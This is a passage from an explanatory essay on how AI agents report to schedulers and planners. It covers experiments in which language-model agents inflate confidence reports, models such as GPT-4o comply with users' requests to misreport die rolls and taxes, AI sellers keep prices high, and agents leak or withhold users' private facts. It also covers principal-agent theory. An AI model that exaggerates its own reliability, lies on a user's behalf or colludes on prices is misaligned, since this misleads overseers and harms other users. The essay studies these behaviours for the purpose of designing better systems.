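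The researchers had a language model act as the agent and told it its true chance of success, so honest overconfidence could not explain inflated reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. By their calculation, reports like these eliminate 68 percent of what users could gain from delegating. Even a user who knows exactly how the agent exaggerates can't recover most of that loss, because the reports no longer separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

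Paying only for success wouldn't be enough in the example above, because bluffing on a hard task would still earn 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average. If the agent also forfeits a deposit of 1 when it fails, bluffing earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, while an easy task still earns 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. This deposit is far smaller than those van der Krogt and colleagues needed, because here a failure spoils only one task, not everybody's plan. A language model might not respond to a deposit as this arithmetic suggests.

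### People who let a machine do the lying

In the experiments described so far, the agents chose the lies. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied the people giving the instructions. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

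Honesty depended heavily on how people instructed the machine. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a 3. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 percent asked for full honesty. Cheating also rose when people could choose example data for the machine to learn from. It seems that many people who won't write "report a 6 when you see a 3" are willing to turn a dial toward profit.

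Other experiments let people write instructions in ordinary language to either a human agent or a language model. They used the die task and a tax task, in which people reported income that would then be taxed. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. However, most human agents refused to cheat to the full extent requested, while models such as GPT-4o usually complied. Telling the models specifically not to misreport in the task at hand reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

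These models are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the effect of the dial doesn't depend on which model is used, and it is the more worrying finding for a planner. Most people give their agents goals rather than rules. A user can write "get my job run tonight" without lying, and may never find out that the agent lied.

Cheating is also easy in the die task because the money comes from the experimenters. If Rosa exaggerated, Nadia would lose her launch tests, and some people who would cheat experimenters might not do that to a colleague. But Rosa may not know that Nadia exists, so this concern may not restrain her.

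### Loyalty to the user and candor to the planner

An agent that refuses to lie to a planner can still fall short of honesty by withholding information, and its user may prefer that it does. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks the buyer's agent how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid answer helps the seller and hurts the buyer, whom the agent is supposed to serve.

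One paper defines an agent as loyal if it doesn't leak private information that the other side could exploit and doesn't let the other side's manipulative claims change its decisions. Current models are not especially loyal in this sense. For example, in a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints.

The researchers trained three small open models to do better. During training, the model replies to a counterparty in a negotiation or dispute. A second model, which hasn't seen the user's private file, tries to work out the private facts from that reply. The reward for a reply is

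$$R = U - 0.5\,L,$$

where $U$ measures progress on the user's task and $L$ is the share of private facts that the second model recovered, weighted by how damaging they are. Both run from 0 to 1. Training cut leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter models, and improved task performance by up to 11 points. The second model never learned during training, so a cleverer opponent might extract more.

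Suppose Rosa's agent is trained with the same reward, and the only private fact is that her job can wait until Friday. If the agent tells the scheduler this, $L = 1$, and if she then gets no tokens tonight, $U = 0$, so the reward is −0.5. If the agent states only the size of the job and the job is run, the reward is 1. Training would therefore teach the agent not to disclose that the job can wait.

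*Loyal Agents* allows for information that the task requires the agent to share, and limits withholding to facts that the other side could exploit. Rosa's deadline fits both categories, because the scheduler can't do its job well without it and Rosa loses by revealing it. The conflict is over whether her agent should share or withhold it, and a company that sells agents to users will probably decide this differently from one that runs the scheduler.

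A strategyproof rule removes the conflict between loyalty to the user and candor to the planner. In the second-price auction, Ana's agent can tell the planner that the slot is worth 8 to her without making her worse off. This holds only if the planner doesn't use the number later. If it uses her 8 to set a minimum price next week, she is in the same position as the Soviet factory that revealed how much it could produce, and a loyal agent should have withheld the number.

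Where no such rule is available, the planner can still discourage agents from withholding facts. Suppose agents may withhold facts but never state false ones. The scheduler could announce that it will assume any job can wait until Friday unless the agent says otherwise. Nadia's agent would then say that her job is urgent, while Rosa's agent would stay silent, so the scheduler would correctly conclude that Rosa's job can wait. As before, Rosa can get around this by falsely telling her truthful agent that the job is urgent.

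### Treating the agents as employees

Economists have long studied principal-agent problems, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more and has different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this theory fits teams of AI agents under a supervisor. The supervisor can't see everything its subordinates have read, how they reached their answers, or what they did along the way. If the subordinates' goals also differ from the supervisor's, the team's results will fall short of what the supervisor wanted, a gap known as agency loss.

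The theory separates hidden information, which an agent exploits by overstating its chance of success, from hidden action, which it exploits by accepting a job and then slacking. Screening and tests help with hidden information, while monitoring and pay for results help with hidden action.

The paper's own example shows that a remedy can cost more than the problem. An employer can't see whether a gold miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. A wage $w$ gives the miner utility $\sqrt{w}$, and hard work lowers his utility by 10. Rauba and colleagues conclude that a $100 bonus for a big find makes him work hard and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to $1,433. But with that bonus, working hard adds at most 10/3 to his expected utility from pay, which is less than the 10 he loses. He would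 need a bonus of at least $900, which would reduce the employer's expected profit to $900 or less.

But with that bonus, hard work gives the miner $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 - 10 = -3.3$, and slacking gives him $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 = 3.3$. He will slack. For hard work to be worthwhile, the bonus $w$ has to satisfy

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\sqrt{w} \ge 10,$$

which means at least $900. The employer's expected profit is then only $900, so it does better to pay nothing and put up with the slacking. The general argument survives this slip, but a planner shouldn't assume that every incentive problem is worth fixing.

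It is also unclear how well the analogy fits. A miner wants money whatever his employer says, whereas a language model's goals come largely from its training and its prompt. The supervisor often writes the prompt and can leave out any mention of the agent's own score. A supervisor doesn't have that option when the agents belong to users. Rosa's agent works for Rosa, so the scheduler is closer to a counterparty than to a boss.

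### Whether the prompts produced the lies

An obvious objection to most of these experiments is that the researchers set the models up to lie. They instructed the relay to care about its own score, and they gave the agent in the confidence experiment a fee to earn. Shi and colleagues asked for an intended action and an intended announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ. All the payoffs were also points in games that resemble textbook exercises, where bluffing may be part of playing well and isn't usually considered lying.

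In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three AI sellers set prices and could message one another. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. There were very few runs, but the results fit the suspicion that a few sentences of prompt can change agents' behavior a lot. The 56 percent figures for the relay and for the confidence reports therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how often deployed agents lie.

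Users will give their agents exactly this sort of instruction, so the objection gives less reason to ignore the results than it seems to. Someone who hires an agent to book a scarce appointment wants the appointment and will prompt the agent accordingly. If most of the agents a planner deals with have been prompted this way, it matters little whether they would lie unprompted. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the matching experiment, where the agents had the same selfish goal under every rule and were still nearly always honest under the simplest one.

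No experiment has yet varied the agents' goal and the scheduler's rule separately. One could do so with Rosa's scheduler. Half of the agents would be told to get their user's job run, and the other half only to describe it. Half of each group would face a scheduler that rewards claims of urgency, and the other half one that ignores them. If agents exaggerated only when they were told to get the job run and the scheduler rewarded exaggeration, the operator could fix the problem by changing the rule, without changing users' prompts. If they also exaggerated to a scheduler that ignores urgency, changing the rule wouldn't be enough.
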